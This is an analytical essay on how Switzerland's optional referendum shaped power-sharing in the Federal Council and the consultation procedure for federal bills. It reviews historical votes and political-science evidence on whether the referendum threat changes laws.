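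The Federal Assembly, not the voters, elects the Swiss Federal Council. It fills the seven seats one at a time by majority vote, so a party with a parliamentary majority can take all of them. The Radicals had such a majority for decades after defeating an alliance of Catholic cantons in a short civil war in 1847. According to Kobach's *The History of Direct Democracy in Switzerland* (1993), they protected this majority by gerrymandering and by keeping some opponents off the voting register.

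The Radicals wanted a stronger central state, while Catholics and many Protestant conservatives wanted to leave power with the cantons. These opponents usually lost in parliament, but after 1874 they could force a popular vote on Radical laws. By Kobach's count, they and their allies challenged 14 laws between 1875 and 1884, and voters rejected 11.

### The votes the Radicals lost

The school decree of 1882 told the interior department to find out how cantons were meeting the 1874 constitution's requirement to provide free, compulsory primary schooling under state control. It also created one new post, an "education secretary" with a salary of 6,000 francs. The decree looked minor, but during the debate a Catholic member of parliament quoted an unpublished paper by Federal Councillor Carl Schenk showing that the department was already planning a far-reaching law to free schools from church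 influence.

Opponents collected more than 180,000 signatures, six times the number they needed. Turnout reached a record 75.6%, and only 35.1% voted for the decree (Rielle 2010, *Erfolgreicher katholisch-konservativer Kreuzzug gegen den «Schulvogt»*).

Two years later the conservatives challenged four measures at once, which critics and supporters alike came to call the "four-humped camel". Voters rejected all four on 11 May 1884. The main target was a measure that would have let the Federal Council move politically sensitive criminal cases from cantonal to federal courts. It stemmed from a fight at a shooting festival in Ticino in 1876, in which four people died, and it won 44.0% of the vote. Rielle (2010), in *Ein lokaler Konflikt steht am Anfang eines konservativen Grosserfolgs*, explains that the conservatives also challenged three financial measures to attract voters who disliked bureaucracy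 and waste. These concerned licence fees for travelling salesmen, 10,000 francs for the Swiss legation in Washington (38.6% in favour) and a new secretary in the justice department (41.1%).

Nobody in the Council of States had voted against creating the post of justice secretary. As Rielle points out in *Konservatives Vierfachreferendum verhindert auch einen neuen Kaderposten beim Bund* (2010), probably nobody would have challenged it on its own. The Radicals could hardly have saved the post by softening the text, because their opponents were really objecting to Radical rule.

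The Radicals still did not give up a seat. Over the next six years opponents challenged only two laws and lost both votes. Kobach credits this calm to the election of Joseph Zemp, a Catholic-Conservative from Lucerne, to the Federal Council, which he dates to 1884. But the Council's records show that Zemp did not join until the end of 1891, so the calm must have had another cause.

In March 1891 a law on pensions for federal officials won 20.6% of the vote. A much more important defeat followed on 6 December, when voters rejected the state's purchase of the Swiss Central Railway. The Federal Council had said that this purchase would settle the nationalisation of all the railways and leave only the timing open. Catholic and Protestant conservatives forced the vote, and Social Democrats helped collect signatures. Some opponents rejected state railways in principle. Others thought the price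 too high, and people in western Switzerland feared for the planned Simplon tunnel through the Alps.

Only 31.1% voted for the purchase. Emil Welti, the Federal Councillor responsible, resigned, and parliament chose Zemp to replace him (Bolliger 2010, *Die Konservativen stellen das Signal für die Bahnverstaatlichung auf Rot*).

### What each side gained

Linder and Mueller describe the offer of a seat in government as a deal. The Catholic-Conservatives had little prospect of ever winning a parliamentary majority, so they could expect more from partial cooperation than from permanent opposition. In government, they had a say in bills before these reached parliament. The Radicals had a large majority, but it was of little use if voters kept rejecting its laws. They expected their new partners to help build compromises that could survive a referendum and then to defend them.

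The railways were an early test. Zemp, who had opposed the 1891 purchase, now took charge of railway policy. According to Swissvotes, he was sceptical of nationalisation at first but later argued firmly for it. In February 1898, 67.9% of voters approved a law creating the federal railways. The proposal differed from the one they had rejected six years earlier, so Zemp's change of mind can't fully explain the result, but the government now had a leading Catholic-Conservative on its side.

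The governing parties still lost referendums after giving their opponents one seat. Swissvotes records that voters rejected a law on Swiss diplomatic representation in 1895 and another on the livestock trade in 1896.

### From one seat to the "magic formula"

The table shows how the seven seats changed hands. The Catholic-Conservatives later became the Christian Democrats, and the farmers' party became the SVP.

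| Elected in | Radicals | Catholic-Conservatives / Christian Democrats | Farmers' party / SVP | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1891 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1919 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1929 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1943 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1954 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1959 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2003 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Historians disagree about two of these dates. Linder and Mueller place the second Catholic seat in 1908, but the Swiss Federal Council's records show that the Catholic whom parliament elected that year took over Zemp's seat. They also date the farmers' seat to 1928, but parliament elected the party's first Federal Councillor, Rudolf Minger, in December 1929, according to Giudici and Stojanović's *Die Zusammensetzung des Schweizerischen Bundesrates nach Partei, Region, Sprache und Religion, 1848–2015* (2016).

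The Social Democrats waited longest to join the government. By 1935 they were the largest party in the National Council, with 27% of its seats, but the other parties still refused to admit them. They entered the government in 1943, were out for several years in the 1950s, and returned in 1959 with two seats. The new distribution, two seats each for the three largest parties and one for the farmers' party, became known as the "magic formula". It lasted until 2003, when the SVP, by then the largest party, gained a second seat by taking one from the Christian Democrats.

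### How much did the referendum have to do with it?

Linder and Mueller name federalism, proportional representation and direct democracy as causes of power-sharing, and consider direct democracy the most important. Other accounts emphasize the Second World War more. Each explanation fits some changes in the table better than others.

The referendum stopped two Radical measures that the Catholic cantons had failed to block in the Council of States, despite their strong position there, which suggests that federalism was not the main cause of power-sharing. The school decree passed the Council of States by 22 votes to 19, and the measure on criminal cases by 21 to 18. Both then failed in a popular vote that did not require a majority of cantons. Constitutional amendments did require one, and the Catholic cantons helped to defeat a new constitution in 1872, after which the Radicals scaled back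 their plans for centralisation. Federalism also gave the conservatives something to defend and strongholds in which to organise.

The National Council has been elected by proportional representation since 1919, so parties that gained votes should then have gained government seats. In 1919 the Radicals did lose their parliamentary majority, falling to 37.8% of the seats in the Federal Assembly, and the Catholic-Conservatives received their second government seat. The farmers' party rose from 1.7% to 13.3% of the Assembly but entered the government only ten years later. *Changes in the Partisan Composition of the Swiss Government* (Caluori and Hug 2005) found that election results predicted changes in government best with a delay of up to two elections. The SVP gained its second seat unusually quickly, in 2003.

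Proportional representation can't explain the seat given up in 1891, and it doesn't explain why the coalition became so large. After 1919 the Radicals needed partners to win votes in parliament, but together with the Catholic-Conservatives and farmers they had enough votes without the Social Democrats. The referendum offers a reason to include a party whose votes in parliament aren't needed, because that party can still defeat a law in a popular vote.

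The war is a more convincing explanation for the Social Democrats' entry into government in 1943. They had been strong enough for a seat eight years earlier, but the need for national unity had grown since then. The threat of a referendum was also weaker than usual, because the Federal Council was making much of the country's law by emergency ordinance, which voters could not challenge. But the war had been over for 14 years when the Social Democrats returned to government in 1959.

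If the referendum were the main reason for sharing power, a party should have gained a seat in government soon after showing that it could defeat the government. The Catholic-Conservatives gained one in 1891, within weeks of defeating the government in a railway referendum. But the Social Democrats, who had helped to force the same vote, waited another 52 years, so the power to challenge laws was clearly not enough to get a party into government.

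Comparisons with other countries also suggest that the referendum alone doesn't explain power sharing. Parties in many American states don't share power even though those states hold referendums, while Dutch and Belgian parties do so without relying on them. Linder and Mueller reply that Dutch parties negotiate a coalition after an election, whereas the referendum puts Swiss parties under permanent pressure to cooperate. This pressure is a good reason to think the referendum has helped keep the Swiss coalition together. The referendum also explains the opposition's first seat in government better than other explanations do, but elections and the war explain more about who joined later and when. Minutes and letters in which party leaders gave their reasons would be stronger evidence than the order of events.

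### Governing parties that fight their own government

Nothing obliges a Swiss governing party to honor the power-sharing agreement. Parliament can't bring down the Federal Council with a vote of no confidence, so parties can reject its bills without risking the government's survival. A governing party that loses a vote in parliament can also collect signatures for a referendum against the law and keep its seats on the Federal Council. In the 1930s, so many groups, including interest groups close to the governing parties, challenged laws that lawmaking stalled. Even when a national party supports a bill, one of its cantonal branches may call a referendum against it.

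The SVP and the Social Democrats have often opposed the government to which they belong. The SVP forced the 2017 vote on the energy law, and the Social Democrats led the challenge to the withholding tax reform that voters rejected in 2022. A seat in government doesn't guarantee much influence over a particular bill. Linder and Mueller write that in the 1980s the three centre-right governing parties regularly outvoted the left on public finance, energy and the environment. The Social Democrats shared responsibility for the government but had little power to change its policies on these subjects, and referendums gave them another chance to stop those policies.

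The other parties can punish a partner by refusing to re-elect its Federal Councillors, but they rarely do. Christoph Blocher, the SVP's dominant figure, entered the government in 2003 and kept acting as the party's informal leader. In December 2007, Social Democrats, Christian Democrats and Greens replaced him with a more moderate SVP member. The SVP expelled both its Federal Councillors from its parliamentary group and declared "fundamental opposition".

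That opposition lasted about a year. When one of the two expelled members resigned in late 2008, the SVP quickly proposed Blocher for the seat again. Parliament instead elected Ueli Maurer, another former party leader, who beat a more moderate SVP politician by 122 votes to 121. The party regained its second seat in 2015. Linder and Mueller conclude that no single party can break up the system, because the others still have to cooperate. The episode also suggests that the SVP, the party best equipped to oppose the government from outside, thought it could achieve more in government.

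Open conflict between governing parties hasn't paralysed parliament. A study of about 8,000 National Council decisions from 1995 to 2004, which Linder and Mueller cite, found very few cases in which members could not reach a decision. The parties that formed the majority varied by subject, and the centrist Radicals and Christian Democrats were on the winning side most often.

### Does co-optation reward the wrong people?

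Bringing opponents into government to stop them from blocking it is called co-optation, and it limits democratic choice. Voters who are unhappy with the Swiss government can shift a seat or two at most, and they have no opposition ready to replace it with a different programme.

Co-optation may also favour groups for their power to obstruct. A group's bargaining strength depends on how well it can organise and whether it can withhold something others need. Companies defending a specific advantage therefore tend to be strong negotiators, while consumers, who are numerous but hard to mobilise, tend to be weak. The negotiating groups can also make absent people pay for their agreement. In an example from Linder and Mueller, employees accept longer hours in exchange for an extra week of holiday, and lower benefits for future employees fund the holiday.

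The political scientist Raimund Germann wanted Switzerland to replace concordance with competition between a government and an opposition. The economist Silvio Borner also called for more political competition, arguing that powerful interest groups encouraged companies to seek favours from the state instead of competing in the market. Both admitted that their plans would require less direct democracy, a more centralised state and a weaker second chamber. Few politicians or voters were interested in plans that required these changes.

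Defenders of the Swiss system reply that its voters can reject laws one by one, even though they can't replace the government. British voters can replace a whole government but have little say until the next election. Weak groups as well as strong ones can use the referendum, so people whom the negotiators ignored have a last chance to block the resulting law.

The history of the 1880s supports the defenders on one point, that giving the Catholic-Conservatives a seat made the government more representative. The conservatives could block Radical laws because most of those voting agreed with them, while the Radicals owed part of their parliamentary majority to gerrymandering. This argument is weaker today, because the National Council already reflects the parties' shares of the vote and a small, well-organised group can force a referendum that most people never asked for.

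The defenders' reply is also weaker when voters want change but can't agree on what it should be. For more than 20 years, Swiss voters rejected proposals to liberalise abortion, proposals to restrict it, and a compromise that would have let each canton decide. In other countries an election can end such a deadlock by bringing in a new majority, but in Switzerland the same parties stayed in government and the old law stayed in force.

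## How do Swiss officials find out who would fight a bill?

The parties in the Swiss government can't speak for every group that might collect 50,000 signatures, so officials ask cantons, parties and interest groups for their views before a bill reaches parliament. Some of these outsiders may sit on an expert committee that helps write the bill. Many more comment on a finished draft through the consultation procedure.

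### From first draft to parliament

An official or a working group in the federal administration usually writes the first draft of a bill, as Sciarini (2022) explains in *Le processus législatif*. The Federal Council can also appoint an expert committee to write or revise it. According to Linder and Mueller, the government looks for members who know the subject and represent the groups the law would affect, so that disputes come up early.

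Raimund Germann and his colleagues studied these committees in the early 1980s, when there were more than 300. Organisations able to force a referendum held less than 20% of the seats, while public officials and academics together held just over half. Members rarely mentioned a referendum openly, but the possibility of one still affected their negotiations.

In 1971–1976, expert committees helped prepare 37% of the measures open to a popular vote, but in 2011–2015 they helped prepare only 8%. Sciarini suggests that the administration now has more specialists of its own and that committees have become too divided to produce compromises. Over the same period, the share of measures that went through a consultation procedure rose from 39% to 53%.

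Article 147 of the 1999 Swiss constitution requires the authorities to invite cantons, parties and interested groups to comment on important legislation and treaties. The *Federal Act of 18 March 2005 on the Consultation Procedure*, or Consultation Act, sets out the details. A consultation should show whether a proposal is factually sound and workable, and whether the public would accept it.

Under Article 5 of the Consultation Act, the Federal Council opens consultations on the most important drafts and its departments open the others. If parliament is writing a bill itself, the responsible committee opens the consultation. The authorities always invite the cantons, the parties in parliament and the national federations of municipalities, cities, mountain regions and the economy, as Sägesser (2007) describes in *Die Berücksichtigung von Stellungnahmen zu Vernehmlassungen durch Bundesrat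 und Parlament*. They also invite other groups they think the bill would affect. The Federal Chancellery announces every consultation publicly, and anyone may reply. Article 7 of the Act gives respondents at least three months.

The department in charge then summarises the replies in a public report and privately advises the Federal Council on which objections to accept. The Federal Council can drop the project or send a revised bill to parliament. The bill comes with a "message", a document that must set out the main objections and alternatives and the government's response to them.

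### How a reply conveys a threat

A reply can convey a threat without mentioning a referendum. Linder and Mueller explain that groups state the conditions on which they would support or fight a bill. For example, a trade union might accept a higher retirement age only if low earners receive larger pensions. Officials have reason to take this condition seriously because they know the union can collect 50,000 signatures. They try to keep the parts of a draft that have enough support and to avoid leaving any participant worse off than before.

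The law requires officials to weigh the replies rather than just count them, but leaves them a lot of discretion. In 1957, as Bieri (2018) recounts in *Das Parlament und die Vernehmlassung*, the Federal Council told parliament that it couldn't treat all replies equally because some organisations mattered more to the country than others. A short objection from an organisation that can run a national campaign may therefore carry more weight than detailed criticism from one that can't.

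Officials learn more from the replies about organisations than about voters. Sciarini notes that an organisation's leaders, or even a single employee, may write its reply, and its members may disagree with them.

Officials also consult for reasons other than fear of a referendum. Christe, Gava and Varone (2016), in *Consultations et groupes d'intérêt*, counted 946 consultation procedures between 2006 and 2014, and 53% of them concerned ordinances, which voters can't challenge by referendum. Officials also need to hear from the cantons because the cantons will have to carry out much of the resulting law.

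### The Radio and Television Act

Sägesser traced how the Radio and Television Act changed from the consultation draft, through the Federal Council's bill, to the act that parliament passed on 24 March 2006. He identified 22 demands in the replies and scored how far each later version met them, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The table shows seven of these demands. The SRG is the Swiss public broadcaster.

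| Demand | Main supporters | Federal Council's bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a ban on sponsorship | 13 cantons, three governing parties, business and union federations | 10 | 10 |
| Give private broadcasters a share of the licence fee | 15 cantons, Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, farmers' union | 10 | 10 |
| Don't let the Federal Council appoint the SRG's entire top leadership | 21 cantons, three governing parties | 7 | 8 |
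| Drop an advisory council for the SRG | 11 cantons, Radicals | 0 | 10 |
| Drop limits on the SRG's specialist channels | 7 cantons, SVP, Social Democrats | 0 | 10 |
| Drop limits on the SRG's regional programmes | 15 cantons, SVP, Social Democrats, union federation | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen advertising rules for private broadcasters | 6 cantons, three governing parties, business federation | 0 | 0 |

Sägesser gave each demand two points for every governing party or national federation that supported it, and one for every canton or smaller party. Five of the seven demands with at least 20 points scored 8 or more in the final act, compared with only five of the other 15. This fits the idea that officials and parliament keep what has broad support, although in the last two rows even powerful supporters failed completely.

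The documents show what the groups asked for and what changed afterwards, but not why. The Federal Council may have dropped the ban on sponsorship because it feared a referendum or because the critics had better arguments. It may also have expected to lose in parliament, where the three governing parties that opposed the ban together held a majority.

Nobody forced a vote on the act, although the broadcasting fee challenged in 2015 was a later amendment to it.

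### Does consultation prevent referendums?

Sägesser examined 14 acts from 2006 and early 2007, including the Radio and Television Act. All 14 changed after consultation, most substantially, and the authorities almost rewrote two. The average score for meeting demands was 4.6 out of 10. Nearly all the acts were new or completely revised, so smaller amendments may change less.

Opponents forced votes on two of the 14 acts, and voters upheld both. The share challenged is higher than the usual 6% or so, but Sägesser had included one of the two, a change to disability insurance, because opponents had challenged it. His sample therefore can't show whether consultation makes a referendum more or less likely.

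Consultation on the other challenged act, which covered family allowances, revealed a conflict but didn't resolve it. Three governing parties and five cantons argued that the economy couldn't bear higher social contributions. Thirteen cantons and the trade association wanted to stop individual cantons from paying more than the act required. Parliament did little about the first objection and nothing about the second, and opponents announced a referendum as early as the National Council's final vote.

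The Family Allowances Act scored only 2.8, but three acts with lower scores went unchallenged. They concerned electricity supply, beer tax and loan guarantees for small businesses.

In a broader test covering the 1995 to 1999 parliamentary term, Sciarini and his colleagues found no evidence that expert committees or consultation reduced later conflict over a bill, either in parliament or at the referendum stage. Officials consult more on bills they expect to be controversial, which could hide any benefit from consulting. The researchers allowed for other characteristics of each bill, but it is hard to measure how much conflict there would have been without consultation. The evidence that drafts change after consultation is therefore much better than the evidence that these changes prevent referendums.

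### Parliament reopens the bargain

An agreement reached during consultation is useful only if parliament keeps it. In interviews about the main decisions of 1971–1976, 78% of participants considered the stages before parliament the most important, and 22% named parliament. For 2001–2006, the figures were 61% and 39%, Sciarini reports. Parliament strengthened its committees in the early 1990s by making them permanent, and they became a second place for detailed bargaining. As a result, interest groups now lobby members of parliament more actively.

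Parliament can help a group that the government has ignored. The Federal Council's bill on the federal pension fund met none of the demands made during consultation. Parliament then accepted four of seven demands from the fund's governing commission, employers and unions.

Parliament can also undo a compromise. After voters rejected the 2017 pension reform, employers and trade unions agreed on a reform of occupational pensions. A parliamentary majority abandoned their agreement in 2021 and refused the concessions the unions wanted, according to SGI's *Switzerland* (2022), a country report on the quality of government. The unions challenged the resulting reform, and voters rejected it in 2024. Nobody knows whether voters would have accepted the original agreement, but parliament had clear warning that the unions would oppose its own version.

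Members of parliament can skip much of the early process by using a parliamentary initiative, which lets a committee write a bill instead of asking the government for one. (It is unrelated to the popular initiative.) Among laws that originated in parliament, the share that began as parliamentary initiatives rose from 30% in the late 1980s to 56% in the mid-2010s.

Committees that write their own bills may still have to consult, but they sometimes decide against it. *Parlamentarische Vernehmlassungspraxis* (Leutwyler 2014) describes two cases in which committees explicitly skipped consultation because the changes were minor, and two in which they skipped it without comment. Committees may also be less willing to change their drafts. The two committee bills in Sägesser's sample, on family allowances and loan guarantees, averaged 1.2 when they left the committees, compared with 4.6 for the Federal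 Council's bills.

The move into parliament has raised fears that interest groups control its members, many of whom hold positions in such groups. In *Lobbying from Within*, Eichenberger (2026) compared members' votes with citizens' votes on the same issues. He found that these ties rarely led members to vote against their own electorate, because the groups and the voters usually wanted the same thing.

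### Too slow and too friendly to lobbies?

In 1963 a National Council member named Schürmann complained that the tax administration had refused to show him the draft of a new tax law. Only the cantons and certain associations could see it at that stage. As Bieri recounts, Schürmann objected that even a lawmaker apparently had to belong to an association to see a draft law.

Anyone can read the drafts today, but few organisations comment on them regularly. Christe and colleagues studied 296 procedures from 2008 to 2011, which drew 18,831 replies. About half came from 2,520 interest groups, and 60% of these groups replied only once. The trade association, the main union federation and Economiesuisse, the largest business federation, each took part in more than half of the procedures.

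The most active group, an employers' organisation called the Centre Patronal, replied to more than 70% of the consultations, although officials had invited it to only a quarter of those it answered. Smaller groups are therefore more likely to be held back by a lack of staff to follow dozens of drafts a year than by a lack of invitations. Christe and colleagues caution that frequent participation doesn't prove influence.

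A group ignored during consultation can still force a referendum, but the groups that reply to consultations most often also have an advantage in the campaign. *From Consultation to Referendum* (Huber 2025) tracked 1,505 groups in newspaper coverage of 40 laws. A few large organisations, mainly business associations, received most of the attention during both consultation and the referendum campaign. Citizen groups slightly improved their relative position during campaigns, but the difference was not statistically significant. A group with little press coverage can still win if enough voters already agree with it.

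Another complaint is that consultation takes too long. In 1996 Max Dünki, a National Council member from a small Protestant party, proposed abolishing it. He called lawmaking long-winded and inefficient, and said replies often came from "the desks of some lobby". The committee that examined his proposal agreed that the replies were not always satisfactory, but valued consultation as a way to find agreement and involve the cantons. The National Council rejected the proposal by 92 votes to 42. Linder and Mueller add that a compromise may take longer to reach but is easier to put into practice, because most of the groups involved are prepared to accept it.

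An organisation needs time to find out what its members would accept, so a rushed reply is a poor guide to whether they would fight a bill. The Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle's *Evaluation der Anhörungs- und Vernehmlassungspraxis des Bundes* (2011), a study by parliament's evaluation unit, drew on a survey and more than 80 interviews. Most participants found consultation useful, but they objected to short deadlines, especially in "hearings", a simpler procedure for less important proposals that had no minimum response period. Some suspected that officials were consulting them only for show. Parliament abolished this simpler procedure from April 2016.

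## How strong is the evidence that the threat changes laws?

The results of Swiss referendums are public, but officials who drop an idea because they expect to lose a vote on it may leave no record. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence to measure how the threat of a referendum affects legislation.

*Legislating or rubber‐stamping?* compares the text, before and after parliamentary debate, of about 1,700 bills that the Swiss parliament adopted between 1995 and 2015. This shows how much parliament changed each bill, but not whether it did so because it feared a referendum. It also leaves out concessions that officials made before a bill reached parliament, and bills they never wrote.

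It is hard to measure how much the national optional referendum changes federal laws, because Switzerland has had it since 1874 and there is no recent period without it for comparison. Many researchers have therefore compared the cantons, which differ in how easily their citizens can force a vote. Their studies agree most clearly that public spending is lower where citizens have more direct say, although other differences between cantons may explain part of the gap. There is also reasonably good evidence that policy comes closer to what the majority wants where citizens can easily force votes. The evidence on federal laws is weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on whether the threat makes laws better.

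### Does policy match what the majority wants?

Leemann and Wasserfallen tested whether cantonal policies matched majority opinion. They chose ten controversial policies that a canton either has or doesn't have, such as a smoking ban or voting rights for foreigners. They surveyed 1,507 voters in 2012 and 431 cantonal politicians in 2013. Policy matched majority opinion in only about half of the 260 cases (ten policies in each of 26 cantons).

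A national survey of that size includes very few people from the smallest cantons, so Leemann and Wasserfallen divided voters into 192 types by sex, age, education and the kind of place they lived in. They used the whole survey to estimate what each type thought, allowing for differences between cantons. They then used census figures to find how many voters of each type lived in each canton.

Policy matched majority opinion more often in cantons where citizens could force votes easily. When politicians and voters were on the same side of an issue, a match was an estimated 17 percentage points more likely with extensive rights than with very limited ones, with a margin of error that just reached zero. The difference was much larger when they disagreed. If 55% of politicians but 45% of voters supported a policy, extensive rights raised the chance of a match by 41 points, with a plausible range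 of 17 to 58.

Policies on which a canton had voted in the previous three years matched majority opinion no more often than other policies. If citizens got their way mainly by winning votes, policies with a recent vote should have matched more often. The result fits the idea that politicians adjust their policies in anticipation of a vote, although a modest effect of voting would be hard to detect with 260 cases.

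Cantons where politicians already followed public opinion might also have been more willing to give citizens extensive rights. To check this, Leemann and Wasserfallen used each canton's rules in the late nineteenth century to predict its current rules, because today's policies can't have influenced those early rules. The results hardly changed. A political culture that has lasted since then could still explain both the rights and the policies.

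The larger problem is that the study's measure of citizens' rights combines referendums with initiatives. A canton may introduce a popular smoking ban because its citizens could otherwise propose one themselves, and a veto alone would not create that pressure. The study is therefore good evidence that direct democracy as a whole changes laws, but weaker evidence that the optional referendum does.

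### What can national votes show?

At the national level, researchers have mostly had to rely on the acts parliament passed and the votes held. In *Direct democracy in Switzerland*, Trechsel and Sciarini (1998) examined all acts since 1947. They found that agreement among political elites affected whether an act faced a vote and whether voters accepted it, but parties' voting recommendations seemed to have little influence on individual voters.

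These findings give lawmakers a good reason to seek broad agreement, but don't prove that the threat of a referendum makes them do so. An uncontroversial act will attract wide support in parliament and few opponents outside it, even if nobody has made concessions.

Sciarini and Tresch (2022), in *Votations populaires*, interpret the small share of acts that opponents challenge as a sign of great unity between the people and the authorities. The share alone can't establish this, but their figures for each decade show how the share has changed. Between 1874 and 1900, opponents forced votes on 26 of 212 acts, or about 12%. Since then the share has been about 6%, although it returned to 12% in the 1930s.

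Lawmakers may have learned after 1900 which bills would provoke a challenge. If giving the Catholic-Conservatives a government seat in 1891 caused the decline in challenges, it did so slowly, because opponents challenged 14% of acts in the following decade. The subjects of legislation and the strength of the parties also changed over these years, so the decline is only weak evidence that lawmakers anticipated challenges.

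Schröder and Wegmann are more sceptical in *Much Ado About (Virtually) Nothing?*, describing referendums in the subtitle as a "less-than perfect means" of aligning elites and voters. To examine whether parliament would have reached the same policies without referendums, they compare the votes of members of parliament with those of citizens on all 348 national initiatives and referendums from 1977 to 2018. They also consider a drawback that most earlier researchers neglected. Different people take part in elections and referendums, so the two may produce contradictory majorities.

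Comparing parliament's decisions with referendum results can easily miss the effect of the threat, though it is a sensible way to judge the votes themselves. A bill that parliament softened enough to prevent a referendum never appears among the 348 votes. If parliament softened a bill and voters then approved it, the case counts as agreement, even though the two might have disagreed about the original version.

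### Do politicians know what voters think?

Politicians can adjust a law to public opinion only if they have some idea of what that opinion is. For *Does Direct Democracy Enhance Politicians’ Perceptions of Constituents’ Opinions?*, Helfer, Wäspi and Varone (2021) surveyed 4,677 citizens in 2018 about nine national proposals, such as raising the pension age to 67 and buying new fighter jets. They also asked members of parliament to estimate how many people in their own cantons supported each proposal. Their analysis covers 97 members.

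The members' estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points. Helfer and colleagues calculate that random guesses would be off by 25, but that figure is right only if a canton is evenly split. If 80% of its voters support a proposal, random guesses will be off by an average of 34 points, so the comparison is a little unfair to the politicians. Still, a politician who overestimates support by 24 points will expect 64% of voters to back a law that only 40% support.

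Members were better informed about subjects that had recently been on the ballot. Their average error was about 19 points on subjects that had gone to a national vote within the previous six years, and 27 points on those that hadn't. They seemed to learn more from close votes than from one-sided ones, perhaps because an intense campaign is easier to remember. Subjects that reach the ballot may also be better known for other reasons, so the vote may not explain the whole difference.

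Politicians who disagreed with most people in their canton made errors about 11 points larger. Helfer and colleagues attribute this to the common tendency to assume that others share one's opinions. A previous vote did not significantly reduce the extra error.

This result counts against the claim that politicians change course when they disagree with voters, because that is when they judge voters' opinions least accurately. It doesn't refute Leemann and Wasserfallen, who studied the policies of whole cantons and not the perceptions of individual politicians. A government can also learn about likely opposition from parties and interest groups. But lawmakers who rely on these groups may respond to the organisations that threaten a vote instead of the majority that would decide it.

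Walder and Giger (2026) found in *Parties’ responsiveness to voters’ positions in a direct democratic setting* that when a party's own voters disagree with the general electorate, the party gives more weight to its own voters. This makes sense for winning elections, but it weakens a referendum's tendency to move policy towards the median voter.

### Does the veto hold back spending and social policy?

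In some cantons, citizens can vote on individual spending decisions as well as on laws. This procedure, called a financial referendum, has given economists a good way to study whether a popular veto restrains government.

Feld and Kirchgässner (2000) concluded that public spending and debt are lower where citizens have direct democratic rights. Later studies that Kübler reviews also found that referendums hold down spending in the cantons. Popular initiatives did not raise spending, although critics had expected them to. A 2010 study by Lars Feld and colleagues found that cantons with more direct democracy redistributed less income.

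These studies agree fairly well, but several of them compare cantons that differ in other ways. Voters who dislike high taxes may want both a small government and the right to veto its spending. In that case, some of the difference in spending between cantons would remain even if a canton abolished the veto.

Giving voters a veto also may not lower spending permanently. Kübler cites John Matsusaka's research, which found that American states with extensive direct legislation taxed and spent less than others during only part of the twentieth century. Matsusaka attributes the difference to direct votes keeping policy close to public opinion, which was fiscally conservative at the time. An electorate that wanted more public services could use the same rights to get them, or at least to prevent cuts.

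The findings on cantonal spending don't carry over directly to federal politics, because Swiss citizens can't force a national vote on the annual budget, only on the acts that create spending programmes or taxes. Opponents of a larger welfare state have used this power, as they did against the health reforms that Immergut studied. Others have used it to defend existing benefits. Voters clearly rejected a higher retirement age for women in 2004, and in 2024 trade unions and tenants used referendums to defeat changes to pensions and tenancy law.

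The optional referendum therefore seems to protect whatever social policy already exists. It probably slowed the growth of the Swiss welfare state, and now makes it harder to cut. Moser similarly argued that the strength of groups defending the status quo doesn't necessarily mean that Swiss voters are conservative or that conservative groups are easier to organise. The decision rules alone could explain that strength, because an optional referendum can only block changes.

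### Whose wishes does Swiss policy follow?

Policy can match majority opinion on most subjects and still favour the rich when rich and poor disagree. Wagner (2021), in *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy*, looked for this bias using 399 survey questions about possible national policy changes, most asked between 1987 and 2017. He checked whether Switzerland adopted each change within four years.

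A policy change that 20% of the public supported had a 0.7% chance of adoption, while one with 80% support had a 36% chance. We would expect this pattern if voters can block laws they dislike, but it doesn't show that the veto caused it. Popular proposals also have better chances in the United States, the Netherlands and Norway, where citizens have far less direct say over national laws.

Rich and poor people usually agreed, differing by an average of only nine percentage points on a proposal. When opinions differed, the views of the rich and well-educated predicted policy best. Several changes passed that most highly educated people supported and most people with little education opposed, but none passed with the reverse pattern of support. Wagner concluded that Swiss policy was about as skewed as policy in countries with little or no direct democracy.

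Wagner's newer research, covering almost 50 years, is more favourable. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want*, he now finds that the rich and well-educated still have more influence over Swiss laws than other citizens do, but less than their counterparts elsewhere. Both his earlier and newer findings point to the limits of a veto, since poorer citizens can use a referendum to stop a law but have no act to challenge if parliament ignores a change they want. Initiatives help more with this problem, and Wagner found that their subjects were closer to the median voter's concerns than those of government bills.

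A politician's background may matter less than these differences suggest. Kläy (2026) found that shared political orientation predicts agreement between Swiss voters and legislators, but shared demographic characteristics do not. Electing more low-income legislators would then do little for poorer voters unless those legislators also shared their politics.

### Does the threat curb special interests or arm them?

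Supporters of the referendum argue that it protects the public from deals between politicians and lobbyists. A company may persuade a parliamentary committee to grant it a subsidy, but the resulting law has to survive a referendum if opponents collect enough signatures. Critics reply that the company can collect signatures too, and so can threaten any law that would cost it money.

Both arguments can be right, because a special interest needs only money and organisation to force a vote but needs a majority to win it. If lawmakers knew exactly what voters thought, they could ignore threats from groups that were bound to lose. Since their estimates of public opinion are often poor, a well-funded group may win a concession that voters would have rejected.

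There is little evidence on how often the threat of a referendum changes laws. Leemann found no systematic sign that parties abuse the optional referendum, but he studied the votes they forced, not the concessions they won by threatening one. Leemann and Wasserfallen say powerful, well-funded interest groups hardly exist in the small Swiss cantons. If so, their encouraging results may not apply to national politics, where such groups are much stronger.

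The win rate of the business federation Economiesuisse, which critics can point to, does not by itself show that its money changes votes. The federation has won 90% of the referendum campaigns it led, according to a study that Swissinfo cites. But the authorities have won 76% of optional referendums since 1947, Sciarini and Tresch report, so a federation that usually took their side would win most campaigns even if its money changed nobody's mind. It could also save its money for campaigns it expected to win.

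The 2024 votes offer some support for the other side, because unions and tenants defeated laws that a parliamentary majority had wanted. But they too are organised interests, so the votes are little evidence about people without an organisation. On the present evidence, the veto is useful protection for any large group that can organise but offers little to people who can't.

### Are the laws better, or only later?

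Economists Frank Bodmer and Silvio Borner asked in 2005 whether direct democracy was partly to blame for Switzerland's economic stagnation. Critics like them argue that frequent votes slow politics when a country needs to adapt quickly. Defenders answer that negotiating takes time but produces laws that more people accept.

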